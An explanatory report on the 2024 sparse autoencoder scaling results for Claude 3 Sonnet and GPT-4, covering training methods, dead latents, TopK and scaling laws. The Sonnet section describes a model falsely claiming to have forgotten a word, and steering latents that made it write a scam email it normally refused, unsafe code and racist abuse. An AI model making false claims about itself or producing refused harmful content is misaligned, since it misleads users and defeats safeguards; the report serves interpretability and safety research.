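# The 2024 sparse autoencoder scaling results from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

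## What a sparse autoencoder does and why its size mattered in 2024

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers in the field hope eventually to explain hallucinations, debug odd behaviour and catch models that deceive their users. Until 2024 most published SAEs covered small research models. Between 21 May and 31 July of that year, three companies published far larger efforts. Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models at the time, OpenAI trained them on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released several hundred for Gemma 2, a family of models whose weights anyone can download.

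### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. The layers communicate through the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe the stream as a bottleneck. Each layer contributes only a small fraction of the total, so a fairly large error in one layer's output does limited harm, while even a small error in the stream can spoil the model's predictions. The layers also contain banks of neurons called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) worked on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer, so an SAE takes less compute to train.

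Interpreting a language model's activations one number at a time, by looking for the text that makes each number large, mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a very small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports that single positions in the residual stream are no more interpretable than directions picked at random.

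The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (concepts it keeps track of) than it has dimensions. Each feature gets a direction in the space of activations, and the directions are almost at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in tiny networks that had to store five invented features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored extra ones, which caused some interference between them.

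A model can represent more features than it has dimensions as long as the features are seldom active together. For example, five features can be assigned directions in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, the readings along the two neighbouring directions are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only feature 1. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, each reads 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.62. The same filter then removes features 1 and 3 and leaves only feature 2, which is inactive.

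If a model represents more features than it has neurons (superposition), some neurons must respond to several features (polysemanticity), as the essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition, and the neurons still responded to several features. They explain this with an example of a neuron that can only be on or off and four features that never occur together, each predicting a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.82 (¾ ln 3) if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.69 (ln 2) if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. This persuaded them to look for feature directions in an already trained model instead.

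### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE does that search in two steps. The encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer list of non-negative numbers, one for each latent. (Anthropic's papers call a latent a feature; Lieberum and colleagues keep the words apart, since a latent may or may not capture a concept that the model really uses.) The decoder gives every latent a fixed direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and adds those directions up, each multiplied by its latent's value, to rebuild the activation:

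$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

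The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. Researchers want to keep the number of active latents small, but that number does not change when a value moves slightly, so ordinary gradient-based training cannot reduce it directly and reduces the sum of the values instead. However, the network could shrink every value and lengthen every direction to match, which would cut the penalty without changing the rebuilt activation. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of the directions, and Templeton and colleagues by including that length in the penalty.

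In a small invented example, the activation is three numbers, (5.2, 4.8, 1.0), and the SAE has eight latents whose directions point to the corners of a cube. Each latent's encoder weights are half its direction, every $b_i$ is −2.5, and the decoder's offset is zero.

| Latent | Direction | Encoder sum | Value after subtracting 2.5 and applying ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 5.5 | 3.0 |
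| 2 | (1, 1, −1) | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | (1, −1, 1) | 0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, 1, 1) | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | (1, −1, −1) | −0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | (−1, 1, −1) | −0.7 | 0 |
| 7 | (−1, −1, 1) | −4.5 | 0 |
| 8 | (−1, −1, −1) | −5.5 | 0 |

Two latents are active. The decoder computes 3 × (1, 1, 1) + 2 × (1, 1, −1) = (5, 5, 1), which differs from the original by 0.2 in two places, a squared error of 0.08. Four different latents can push the first of the three numbers up, so that number viewed alone would look like a polysemantic neuron.

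With $\lambda$ = 1 the loss is 0.08 + 5 = 5.08. Turning on latents 3 and 5 at 0.1 each would make the reconstruction perfect, but it would add 0.2 to the penalty while removing only 0.08 of error, so the optimum leaves them off.

The penalty makes training settle on active values that are too low, even when it has picked the right latents. If the encoder subtracts 2.625 instead of 2.5, the two active values drop to 2.875 and 1.875. The rebuilt activation becomes (4.75, 4.75, 1) and the error grows to about 0.21, but the loss falls to about 4.96 because the penalty fell by more than the error rose. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this shrinkage bias in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. Shrinkage bias explains much of the design work of 2024, when OpenAI's TopK rule and Google DeepMind's Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders each separated the choice of which latents are active from the estimate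 of how strongly they are active.

Three further terms describe any SAE:

- Width, or dictionary size, is the number of latents: eight in the example.
- L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. The example has an L0 of 2 on its single activation. At a given width, a lower L0 usually comes at the price of a larger reconstruction error, so a figure for one means little without the other.
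- A dead latent is one that never activates over a large sample, which Templeton and colleagues set at 10 million tokens. ReLU outputs zero for it on every input, so it receives no gradient, and ordinary training cannot bring it back. A researcher pays to train it and gets nothing.

### From toy data to a one-layer model

The loss above was already in use eighteen months before the large releases. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture, appeared in December 2022, three months after the paper by Elhage and colleagues. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge generated artificial activations from 512 known directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and trained SAEs to recover the directions. Somewhat to their surprise, this worked over nearly a tenfold range of penalty strengths and with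 dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE reconstructed the data well but missed the true directions, so low reconstruction error alone does not show that an SAE has found them. Dead latents appeared when the penalty was too strong or the dictionary too wide. Results on activations from a real language model with 31 million parameters looked different enough that the three wanted more experiments before making any claims about it.

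In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues provided evidence from real models by training SAEs, mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To score the latents automatically, they had GPT-4 describe each latent from passages where it was active, then had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Latents scored much higher than the model's own coordinates and the standard statistical decompositions in the early layers, but the gap narrowed with depth and almost vanished in the last layer. The SAEs also lost a good deal of information. Replacing one layer's activations in the smaller model with the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing among) from 25 to 40. Many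 latents in the MLP layers were dead. A training run took under an hour on a single graphics card, so researchers with little hardware could do this work.

Anthropic's result followed on 4 October 2023. Bricken and colleagues took a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, collected 8 billion activations, and trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072. Their most careful tests concern single latents. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data, 81% of the tokens that activate the latent, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. When they suppressed the latent, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron most correlated with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages. They say they hand-picked these cases because a simple formula can decide, for example, whether a string is Arabic. They had looked for a single number that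 would measure the quality of a whole dictionary but did not find one.

### Why width became the problem

The one-layer experiments gave a specific reason to want wide dictionaries. As Bricken and colleagues increased the width, broad latents split into narrower ones, which they called feature splitting. At a width of 512, one latent represented base64, a way of writing computer data as plain letters and digits. At 4,096 there were three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. A latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing also split into versions for particular subjects. The researchers found this somewhat reassuring, since a narrow dictionary might still be a usable summary of a big model. But finding a rare, specific concept would require a wide one, and a large commercial model presumably represents far more concepts than 512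 neurons can hold.

Wider SAEs cost more to train. Bricken and colleagues gave the example of an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times wider, for which the encoder and decoder each need 10,000 × 1,000,000 weights, about 20 billion together. Because rare concepts appear only in large amounts of text, the SAE might also need a substantial share of the model's own training data. They thought it plausible that the SAE could cost more to train than the model it was meant to explain. They wrote that much of the research agenda would now depend on solving "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", of a kind that the large AI companies were good at.

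At the start of 2024, the open question was, as Templeton and colleagues put it, "will these methods work for large models?" They allowed that the engineering might prove impractical, or that large models might differ from small ones in some more basic way. Only trying the methods on a production model could settle the question, and few organisations outside the companies that owned such models had access to their activations.

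Three companies made large-scale attempts within ten weeks, which raises the questions of how independent their programmes were, what each release added that the other two did not, and whether the openly released SAEs changed who could do this kind of research.

Counterfactual credit is the share of a result's value that the world would have lost, or received later, had its authors not produced it. The 2023 papers show how this differs from credit for being first. Bricken and colleagues describe the work of Cunningham and colleagues as a parallel investigation, and they say that Sharkey and his co-authors deserve credit for concentrating on SAEs while Anthropic was still treating them as one option among several. The Bricken and Cunningham papers came out within weeks of each other, so if either team had stopped, the basic finding that SAEs yield interpretable latents in language models would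 still have appeared that autumn. Each team therefore earns little counterfactual credit for that finding and more for what only its own paper contained, such as the 8-billion-activation training run or the tests on Pythia. Sharkey and colleagues' December 2022 report may deserve more than either, since it helped prompt one team's work. How much more depends on when someone else would have tried the same thing, which we can only guess.

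## Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024

Anthropic published its scaling results on 21 May 2024. Its interpretability team had made larger SAEs a priority since the October 2023 result on a one-layer model. *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes Anthropic published in April, gives the team's size as 17 people, out of perhaps 50 full-time positions in the field worldwide. Templeton and colleagues reported on three SAEs for version 3.0 of Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model, released on 4 March. They used the finished model, which had already been fine-tuned from a text predictor into an assistant.

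### Three dictionaries for one layer

The team trained all three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, partly to save compute and partly because they expected to find abstract concepts in the middle layers. They were also worried about what they call cross-layer superposition, where a single feature is spread over several layers because training does not favor keeping it in one. The residual stream is a running total of the layers' outputs, so it combines the parts of such a feature that earlier layers contribute. It still lacks the parts that later layers add, which the team considers an unsolved problem.

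The SAEs used ReLU activations and an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 5$. Their training data was text similar to Sonnet's own training data, with no images and no conversations between a user and an assistant. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The share of dead latents varied much more between SAEs. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

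| Width | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

The third SAE was eight times as wide as the second but had little more than four times as many live latents. Wider SAEs need more compute per training step, and roughly two thirds of the width of Anthropic's largest SAE ended up useless. In April Anthropic had described a new training recipe that gave under 1% dead latents and worked without trouble at widths in the single-digit millions, which is hard to reconcile with 35% dead latents at 4 million. Templeton and colleagues say only that better training might reduce the number of dead latents. OpenAI showed in June that this was possible, reporting very few dead latents in its own extremely wide SAEs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*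 (2024).

### Dividing the compute

Training an SAE with 34 million latents takes too much compute to repeat until the result is good, so the team wanted to choose the settings beforehand using smaller runs. Language model developers do this with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to small runs and extended to large ones. The April notes applied this method to SAEs trained on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer.

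If the language model and batch size stay the same, the compute $C$ for training an SAE is proportional to its width times the number of training steps. The number of steps also fixes the amount of data, because training uses each activation once. The researchers trained many SAEs with different widths and numbers of steps, and for each level of compute picked the combination with the lowest loss.

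For the May paper, Templeton and colleagues report three regularities. The lowest loss obtainable falls roughly as a power law in compute, the best width and the best number of steps both rise as power laws, and the width rises somewhat faster. In symbols,

$$\text{width} \propto C^{a}, \qquad \text{steps} \propto C^{b}, \qquad a + b = 1,$$

where the exponents must sum to 1 because the product of the two quantities is the compute, and "somewhat faster" means that $a$ is above one half. Take $a = 0.6$ as an invented value. A hundred times more compute would then call for about 16 times as many latents and about 6 times as many steps. The team used its fitted curves to choose the number of steps for the 34-million run, and extended a similar trend to narrow down the learning rate.

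All of this optimises the training loss, which is a stand-in for the researchers' goal of finding latents a person can understand, and the two don't always match. In the April notes, for example, halving the width and doubling the training time sometimes changed the reconstruction error and the L1 term by less than 1% while L0 fell by 30%, so two SAEs with almost the same loss can differ a lot in sparsity.

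Scaling laws also cannot be used to choose $\lambda$, since losses computed with different penalties are not comparable. On the four-layer model, with 131,072 latents, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut L0 from about 82 to 9 and raised the normalised error from about 0.10 to 0.25. Which of those SAEs is better depends on its intended use. Anthropic chose $\lambda$ by looking at which latents seemed most useful, and warned that the link between low loss and useful latents "may break down at sufficient scale".

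### What the latents respond to

The best-known latent in the 34-million SAE responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers guessed that label by reading the passages where the latent is most active. To test it, Templeton and colleagues sampled about 1,000 of the latent's activations from the SAE's training data and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, grade each one from 0 (the concept is unrelated to the text) to 3 (the latent cleanly identifies the text it is active on). Nearly all the strong activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones were more often on references to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges.

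Anthropic's researchers ran the same test on latents for neuroscience, transport infrastructure and tourist attractions, with similar results. They had picked these three and the bridge latent because all four looked easy to interpret. The test does not measure how often a latent responds when its concept appears, so a latent that responded to one mention of the bridge in ten, and to nothing else, would get the top score. The researchers call this missing measure sensitivity and say they had trouble measuring it, because it is hard to produce an unbiased sample of text about a concept. As a basic check, they took the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English. In every case, the bridge latent had the highest average activation of all the latents.

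The Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. This is possible only if Sonnet itself represents pictures and descriptions of a thing in similar directions by its middle layer. The result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use SAEs as a safety check, since such checks are most needed on inputs unlike the training data.

Some latents respond to concepts that can't be identified from a single word. One responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid function inputs, so Anthropic interpreted it as a latent for errors in code, though probably one of many. Another was active on the names of functions that perform addition, including one that did so only by calling another function.

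Both cases were hand-picked, so the team also compared random latents with random neurons. They first checked that the latents were not just copies of neurons: for 82% of the latents they sampled from the 1-million SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3. They then ran 100 random latents and 100 random neurons through a describe-and-predict test like the one Cunningham and colleagues had used, with Opus both writing the descriptions and making the predictions. The latents scored significantly higher on average. However, neurons are a weak baseline. Cunningham and colleagues had also compared their latents with standard statistical decompositions, which the Sonnet paper does not do.

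### Rare concepts and wide dictionaries

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the widest SAE. To study what determines whether a concept gets a latent, they tested 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each example, they gave the model a phrase naming the concept, took the five most active latents on the last token, had Sonnet describe them, and had a person judge whether any description was specific to the concept.

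Whether a concept had its own latent depended most on how often it occurred in the training data. In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the widest SAE, that is somewhat less than once per 12 million tokens. When the team rescaled the curves relating this chance to frequency by each SAE's number of live latents, the three roughly coincided. The team infers that finding a latent for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents. The frequencies are approximate because the team searched for each concept's name as a word, and some names, such as "lead", have other meanings.

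*Scaling Monosemanticity* adds that if an SAE must see each concept some fixed number of times, the data needed should grow in proportion to the number of latents. Since compute is width times steps, it would then grow with the square of the number of latents. Going from 12 million to a billion live latents is a factor of about 83, so compute would grow by a factor of nearly 7,000. This estimate is crude, because it assumes that the share of dead latents stays at 65%, and because the scaling sweep suggested that steps can grow a little more slowly than width. Even so, it gives an idea of why rare concepts take so much compute to reach.

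Wider SAEs split broad latents into narrower ones, as they had in the one-layer model studied by Bricken and colleagues. For example, a San Francisco latent in the 1-million SAE corresponds to two latents in the 4-million SAE and eleven in the 34-million SAE. Wider SAEs also contained new latents, such as a group about earthquakes, that had no counterpart in the 1-million SAE. A concept without its own latent may still be represented by a combination of latents. For example, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

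### Changing the latents and watching the output

To find out whether Sonnet uses these directions, Templeton and colleagues changed them in the middle of a computation, which they call feature steering. They split the activation $\mathbf{x}$ into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, set one latent to a chosen value $c$, and passed the sum of the altered reconstruction and the untouched error on to the later layers. Because the error goes back in, the result is

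$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Steering adds some amount of one fixed direction to the activation, and the SAE's imperfect reconstruction does not degrade it. Anthropic's researchers steered the model at every token.

Anthropic set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest observed value, and Sonnet, when asked about its physical form, claimed to be the bridge. Anthropic then put the altered model online for 24 hours. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, says the model would suggest spending ten dollars on the bridge toll, and that its love story was about a car that longed to cross the bridge. Willison (2024), in a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, describes asking it to name a pet pelican and getting "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion. The demonstration was popular, and it provided a small amount of independent evidence because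 it was the only part of the work that outsiders could try.

Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change". That is fair in the sense that it changed a single direction and involved no prompting or retraining. But according to the paper's methods appendix, interesting results usually required values above the maximum seen in the training data, probably because related latents normally rise together and the experiment moved only one. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated. Steering at ten times the maximum shows that a direction can push the output towards a topic, but it is weaker evidence about what the latent does at ordinary strength.

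The code-error latent gave a more informative result because steering it worked in both directions. With the latent set to three times its maximum activation, Sonnet produced an error message for correct code. At minus five times the maximum, it responded to faulty code with the output the code would have produced without the bug.

The experiment closest to the safety aims of the work concerned honesty. The researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word. A transformer cannot delete something from its input text, but Sonnet normally replied that it had done so. Just before the reply, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers set that latent to twice its maximum, Sonnet gave the word and explained that it could not forget things. Raising a different latent, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer. This is one prompt, which the researchers chose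 because it reliably drew out a false statement, so it shows that such a correction is possible but not how often it would work.

They also used latents to trace intermediate steps. For the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", they set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much this lowered the preference for Sacramento over Albany. The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Ranking latents by activation would not have singled out these five, since the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on that prompt. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts the method mostly found latents tied to the input or the output.

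Researchers had been finding and steering along directions in language models for years without SAEs. One common method subtracts a model's average activations on text without a concept from its average activations on text with it. Templeton and colleagues call this a linear probe when they use it to detect the concept. They compared probes with SAE latents on seven concepts, building each probe from the one or two examples that had been enough to find the latent. Both methods steered equally well for gender bias and agreement. For the other five, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the latent worked. The team could not interpret any of the probe directions from the text that activated them most.

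The comparison favours the SAE by design, because the seven concepts were ones where steering with a latent had already succeeded, and one or two examples are too few to build a good probe. *Scaling Monosemanticity* acknowledges that with more examples, other methods "may be as or more effective". It argues for SAEs mainly on the grounds that a single training run yields millions of directions and can reveal something nobody thought to look for, as it did with the internal-conflict latent. Other researchers later compared SAEs with fully trained probes and with plain prompting.

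### Safety-relevant latents

The latents with alarming labels drew the most attention. They included latents for security holes and hidden backdoors in code, racist and sexist language, flattery, secrecy and power-seeking, and biological weapons. Raising several of them changed the model's output in the expected way. Raising the latent for unsafe code made Sonnet write a program with a memory error that it normally avoided, and raising one for scam emails made it write a scam email that it would otherwise have refused to write. When the team set a hate-speech latent to twenty times its maximum activation, Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it, which the team found unnerving.

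The labels can mislead, though. One latent is labelled "treacherous turns", a phrase AI safety researchers use for a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well. The passages that activate it most are about a company buying a rival with a bait-and-switch, a platform that adds advertisements once it dominates its market, and a prosecutor who goes back on a deal. The paper's appendix gives the same latent a plainer label, people exposing their true goals after a triggering event. Sonnet could easily have learned this idea from ordinary writing, and nothing in the evidence suggests that it applies the idea to itself.

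A similar problem affects the latents for Sonnet's idea of itself. When the researchers asked the model questions such as "How do you feel?", the latents that stood out concerned robots, ghosts, being trapped, and people who give an insincere "I'm fine". The researchers note that Sonnet might use a latent for emotions to deny having any.

Anthropic's researchers write that their work does not show that any of the latents "are *actually* useful for safety", only that many plausibly could be. They find the existence of such latents unsurprising, given how many stories of betrayal and killer robots the training data must contain. They distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and lying. They next wanted to learn when these latents become active, for example during attempts to get round a model's safeguards, or in a model trained to misbehave on a hidden signal.

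### The limits the authors admit, and what Anthropic kept back

"Scaling Monosemanticity" lists the lack of a standard to measure against among the deeper problems. Most machine learning has a target for judging whether a result is right, while an SAE has only its reconstruction error and its sparsity, and nobody knows the correct way to trade one off against the other. The scaling laws describe precisely how to lower the loss but do not settle whether lowering it is the right goal. When the team tried a different penalty to reduce shrinkage, for example, the measured scores improved but the latents became harder to interpret, for reasons the team could not identify. The published SAEs still had shrinkage, and Anthropic later found significant gains from switching to the Gated or TopK designs.

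The other large problem is the amount of compute required. The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet, and that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more compute than training Sonnet had. This judgement was firmer than the one Bricken and colleagues offered in 2023, but it was not a calculation, since the researchers said they had no estimate of how many features there are.

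Anthropic was less guarded in its public summary than in the paper. It argued that because steering changes behaviour in the expected way, the latents are likely to be a faithful part of how the model represents the world. The version posted to the preprint server arXiv on 28 May 2026, two years after the web version, added an abstract in which the researchers concede that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether the latents faithfully capture the model's computations.

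Anthropic withheld the weights of Sonnet and the SAEs, the model's size, and the units on some plots, for reasons of both competition and safety. Readers could browse latents online and see passages from public datasets that activate them, but they could not run the SAEs on their own text. People outside the company therefore could not repeat the forgetting experiment on other prompts or check what share of mentions of the bridge activate the bridge latent.

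### What the paper showed first

Before May 2024, researchers had already studied SAEs on small models and released them for GPT-2, and steering along a chosen direction had a long history. But nobody had published a working SAE for a large model in commercial use. Anthropic called the result "the first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model". The widest SAE had 256 times as many latents as the widest in the one-layer study. The results were strong evidence, at least for one layer of one model, that the method still works on large models.

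The larger model also made new kinds of findings possible. The one-layer model's latents mostly tracked surface patterns such as a script or a data format, whereas Sonnet's included latents for code errors across programming languages and for a landmark across human languages and photographs. The paper also linked a concept's frequency to the number of live latents needed to find it, which let researchers estimate for the first time how wide a dictionary they would need. This link is among the easiest of the paper's main results to test without access to Sonnet, because the test needs only a model, its training data and SAEs of several widths.

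## OpenAI's experiments on GPT-4, June 2024

On 6 June 2024, sixteen days after Anthropic's paper, OpenAI published a paper on the same method, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, with code and a short announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*. The main result was an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. Leo Gao and eight colleagues wrote the paper as a project of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Their paper is mostly about how to train very wide SAEs efficiently and how to evaluate them, whereas Anthropic's is mostly about what Sonnet's latents respond to.

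The team trained its largest SAE on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They chose a late layer because it should contain many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token. Most of the smaller experiments used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model whose residual stream has only 768 dimensions.

### Keeping the k largest latents

The SAEs used an activation rule called TopK, which Makhzani and Frey had proposed for autoencoders in 2013. The encoder first computes one number per latent, as before. The SAE then keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets all the others to zero, and the decoder adds up the directions of the latents that remain. The researcher chooses $k$ before training, so L0 is simply $k$. The loss is the reconstruction error alone:

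$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$$

Here $\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is an offset that the SAE subtracts before encoding and adds back after decoding. The loss has no L1 penalty, because the penalty's only purpose was to keep the number of active latents small, and the TopK rule does that directly.

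Removing the L1 penalty also removes shrinkage. Applying TopK with $k$ = 2 to the eight-latent SAE from the earlier invented example, with the same weights and offsets, keeps the same two latents, with values 3 and 2. Under the L1 loss, lowering both values a little reduced the total loss because it cut the penalty. Under the TopK loss, the same change only adds error, so training does not push the values away from 3 and 2, which are the best possible for those two directions.

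Gao's team tested for shrinkage in real SAEs. They froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searched for the values that best reconstructed each activation. These values were on average higher than the encoder's in the ReLU SAEs, as shrinkage predicts, but not in the TopK SAEs. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two designs, so the TopK SAEs must also have had better directions or picked better latents for each token.

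TopK also has the practical advantage of setting L0 directly, so a researcher can fix the sparsity and compare SAEs on error alone. With an L1 penalty, the researcher picks $\lambda$ and finds out afterwards how many latents are active.

On GPT-2 small, TopK had lower reconstruction error than ReLU at the same L0, and the gap grew as the SAEs got wider. TopK did about as well as the Gated design that Google DeepMind had published in April. Anthropic soon repeated the comparison on its own models and confirmed that TopK clearly improved on its standard SAEs. Its researchers also scored 100 latents by hand, without knowing which SAE each came from, and saw no discernible difference in how interpretable the latents were. By contrast, a penalty Anthropic had tried earlier reduced the error but made the latents harder to interpret.

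However, Anthropic found that TopK produced more dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens. With $k$ = 50, 261 latents were active on more than 1% of tokens, compared with 13 in a standard SAE with an L0 of 38. At $k$ = 100, dozens were active on more than 10% of tokens, and most of these looked uninterpretable. The dense latents they inspected at $k$ = 20 worried them less, and they concluded that SAEs should aim for a low L0, which TopK makes feasible.

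TopK has two further drawbacks. Every token gets exactly $k$ latents, whether it is a comma or the key word of a legal argument. Gao's team thought this was probably suboptimal and would have preferred to fix only the average. The SAE also overfits to its $k$, so the error increases if it is trained with one value and then used with many more latents. Adding a second loss term with four times as many latents, at one eighth of the weight, fixes this but makes the SAE slightly worse at the original $k$. In a forum discussion of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, one of its authors recommended training several SAEs instead, since nobody knew which $k$ gave the most interpretable latents.

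### Keeping latents alive

Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died in the team's test runs on GPT-2 small. They credit two measures with preventing this.

First, the team set the encoder's weights to the transpose of the decoder's before training, so each latent begins by reading along the same direction that it writes. This may help because when such a latent is active, the direction it adds points at least roughly towards the model's activation and reduces the error. If the two directions were unrelated, the latent would often push the reconstruction the wrong way, and training would suppress it, perhaps permanently.

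The second is an extra loss term, which the team calls AuxK. It works as follows:

1. During training, the program flags every latent that has not been active for about 10 million tokens.
2. The SAE rebuilds the activation as usual, which leaves an error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
3. Among the flagged latents, the program takes those with the largest encoder values, typically 512 of them, and uses them to build an estimate $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ of that error.
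4. It adds $\|\mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}}\|^2$ to the loss, typically with a weight of 1/32.

The AuxK loss gives dead latents a gradient they would otherwise lack, which moves them towards representing what the live latents do not capture. It adds only about 10% to the compute, because it reuses the encoder's output, which takes most of the compute to produce.

AuxK resembles "ghost grads", which two Anthropic researchers described in January 2024. By April, Anthropic was also initializing its encoders as the transpose of the decoder, and had dropped ghost grads because fewer than 1% of its latents were dying. The conference version of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes the work on this initialization as concurrent.

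Anthropic's largest SAE finished with 65% of its latents dead, and OpenAI's with 7%. If both started from similar initializations, as the April recipe suggests, AuxK is the obvious candidate to explain the difference. But the two runs also differed in activation rule, batch size and language model, and nobody has published a test that separates these effects at such widths. TopK alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the ReLU SAEs that Gao's team trained for comparison, with other countermeasures, had no more dead latents than their TopK SAEs.

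OpenAI's SAE was about half as wide as Anthropic's but had about a quarter more live latents. Of its 16 million latents, 93% were live, or about 15 million, compared with about 12 million in Anthropic's.

Having more live latents, 15 million against 12 million, does not make OpenAI's SAE better than Anthropic's. Templeton and colleagues worked on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI worked on a late layer of GPT-4. The two models differ in size, and nobody knows how many features either contains, so 15 million may be a smaller share of the total than 12 million. SAEs with the same number of latents can also give very different reconstructions depending on how many latents may be active at once. And a latent counts as alive if it is active once in 10 million tokens, whether or not anyone can interpret it. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide SAE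 with $k$ = 1 could reconstruct perfectly by assigning a separate latent to every possible activation, but it would explain nothing.

### A scaling law with the sparsity in it

Anthropic's scaling study had asked how to get the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Gao's team did this too, and fitted the result in the conference version as

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is the compute as a fraction of what GPT-4's own pre-training used, and $L$ is the normalised error, which is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation. The exponent is small. Ten times more compute removes only about 18% of the part of the error that compute can reduce.

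The team thought this approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs, however. Nobody uses an SAE for its reconstructions. The latents are the product, and a wider SAE finds it easier to get a low error whether or not its latents are better. So they also trained SAEs of each width until the error stopped falling, and fitted the final error to the width $n$ and the sparsity $k$ together:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\,\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\,\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

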